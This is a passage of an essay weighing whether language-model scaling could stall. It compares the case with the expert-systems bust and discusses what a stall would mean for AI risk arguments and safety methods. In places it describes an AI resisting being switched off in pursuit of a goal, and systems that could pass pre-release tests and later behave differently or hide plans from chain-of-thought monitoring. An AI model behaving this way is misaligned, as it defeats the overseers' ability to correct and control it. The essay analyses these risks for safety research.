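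It is uncertain how far this second kind of scaling can go. Patel points out that the benefits of the first stage followed a clear trend over many orders of magnitude of computation, but no comparable trend is public for the later stages. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models would take about a million times as much of this training. Ord had to work from a few published charts, so his estimate could be far off.

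### Do the measurements show a stall?

By the spring of 2026, the measured abilities of the best models were still rising quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure.

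In May 2026, the technology publication Every (2026) reported what it described as large gains within a year on two other tests. Scores had reached roughly 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions, and about 85 per cent on GDPval, which compares models with people on real work.

These tests mostly use tasks with checkable answers, which are also the kind that models can practise on. They are therefore weaker evidence about skills that nobody knows how to grade. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because they still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report also states that progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

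### Who expects the route to end?

Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, where he places expert systems, the technology falls short of inflated expectations, funding disappears and researchers avoid the name of the field. In realism, the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome.

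Language models would lose their central role even under realism. Senator imagines them becoming "just another tool" while new ideas take over research. Expert systems also became one technique among many. The main difference is that under realism the field would get there without a crash.

Richard Sutton expects something similar for a different reason. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models are partly "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his "Bitter Lesson". He thinks a model that imitates text learns what a person would say but not what will happen if it acts. He also thinks such a model has no goal, so it can't learn from experience whether an action was good.

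Patel replied that imitation could be a starting point. A language model already gets some answers right, so people can train it further on the results of its own attempts, as they did with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. He agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to that approach.

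Practice on tasks whose results are checked weakens Sutton's objection, because it gives the model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded. But the model learns this way only during training, in environments that people have built, whereas Sutton wants systems that keep learning while in use. If language models gradually acquired this ability, he and Patel could disagree about whether the old approach had ended or continued.

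Yann LeCun is more dismissive of language models. In an April lecture at Brown University, he said they are helpless in the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build world models, which predict the state of the world after a given action and can therefore compare possible plans. They would learn from video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference that summer, he cited the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence for his view.

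LeCun has a commercial interest in the question, since his company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. He has also underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that even a far more powerful text-trained model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the following year. His argument about robots is stronger, because controlling a machine requires fast reactions to camera images and other signals that text describes badly.

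Recent results support people who expect scaling to continue. SemiAnalysis argues that major gains are coming from using more computation to let models practice tasks, and that OpenAI has now fixed the problems that had held back its base models. Some people also expect these methods to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. But a program can be excellent at research without learning as a child does, just as MYCIN could prescribe for meningitis without having studied medicine. Whether it could solve this particular problem depends on whether the problem can be broken into tasks that someone can check.

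### What would remain of the case for catastrophe?

The case that advanced AI could be catastrophic rests on claims about when very capable systems will arrive and why they would be dangerous. The end of scaling would affect these two kinds of claims differently.

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive start from the growth of computation. Suppose a forecaster finds that every tenfold increase in computation has brought a similar gain in ability, and that three more increases would produce a system able to do most research. If computation grows tenfold every two years, the system arrives in six years. If the gains stop after the first increase, the forecast no longer gives a date. Computers would continue to improve, but the forecaster would not know how much computation a different method would need, or whether anybody had found one.

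The arguments about danger mostly do not depend on how the system works. One is that a system effectively pursuing almost any goal will tend to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal while off. This applies to any sufficiently capable system with a goal, including one built from rules. Senator names superhuman intelligence as the danger if scaling succeeds, but it would be just as dangerous if another method produced it.

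Some proposed successors fit the argument about goals even better than language models do. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he wants systems that change their behaviour to get more reward. LeCun argues that a system is safer if it can predict the results of its actions. This ability would help a system avoid accidents, but it would also help a system with a harmful goal achieve it.

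The expert-systems bust shows that a long pause in AI can be mistaken for its end. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. If AlexNet's victory in 2012 marks the recovery, AI recovered through a different approach about 25 years after the collapse began. Someone who doubted in 1987 that machines would soon become very capable would have been right for a long time, but wrong to conclude that the whole idea was finished.

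The gap before a successor to language models emerges could be much shorter than the one that followed expert systems. Neural networks had to wait for the web and for graphics chips, whereas a new method could use the huge data centres already built. Investors are also funding alternatives, such as LeCun's company, before any stall has happened. Patel, who thinks current methods are missing something important, still expects general machine intelligence within a decade or two. A financial crash could lengthen the gap, though, because the AI winter made it harder to fund every kind of AI, not only expert systems.

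Today's models would also stay in use after a stall, and people could go on using them for cyberattacks and fraud. *International AI safety report 2026* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), an Australian government summary, notes growing evidence of such harms. A stall would give governments and companies more time to deal with them.

### Would safety methods carry over?

The change from expert systems to neural networks also made AI systems harder to inspect. A safety inspector could in principle have read all of MYCIN's rules. As Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, the weights of a neural network do not correspond to particular pieces of knowledge in any documented way. The network therefore cannot explain an answer as MYCIN could. Senator thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, for people to examine the weights.

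If regulators in 1987 had required every AI program to list the rules behind its decisions, the requirement would have suited MYCIN, although XCON's rules were already hard to follow even for the people who maintained them. It would have been useless for AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights and no rules.

Some current safety methods could become obsolete in the same way. Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before answering, and researchers read these steps for signs of deception or dangerous plans. A world model of the kind LeCun proposes would compare predicted states of the world and might never put its plans into words. Testing a model before release relies on it staying much the same afterwards, but a system that learned continually, as Sutton wants, could pass every test and later behave differently.

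Methods that depend less on a system's internal workings should last longer. A company can limit which computers a system can access, require a person to approve payments, or keep a record of what the system does, whether it runs on rules or on weights. Researchers who think scaling may stall have more reason to work on such methods. But neglecting methods designed for language models would be a mistake, since those models are the most capable systems in use and may remain so.

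### How much can one case establish?

The end of one approach is very weak evidence of how likely another is to end. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an outcome has occurred s times in n comparable cases and nothing else is known, its probability in the next case is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With expert systems as the only case, the probability that a stalled approach has ended is 2 ÷ 3 (67 per cent). If neural networks, which recovered, count as a second case, it falls to 2 ÷ 4 (50 per cent). If their two declines count separately, it is 2 ÷ 5 (40 per cent).

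None of these figures is a serious forecast, because the answer depends on how someone counts and the cases differ in important ways. They also apply only after a stall. Suppose, for illustration, that scaling has a 30 per cent chance of stalling in the next ten years and that a stall has a 50 per cent chance of being permanent. The chance of a permanent stall beginning in that period is then 15 per cent. The history of expert systems helps in estimating whether a stall would be permanent. The supply of data, the cost of new skills and the latest measurements are much better evidence on whether scaling will stall at all.
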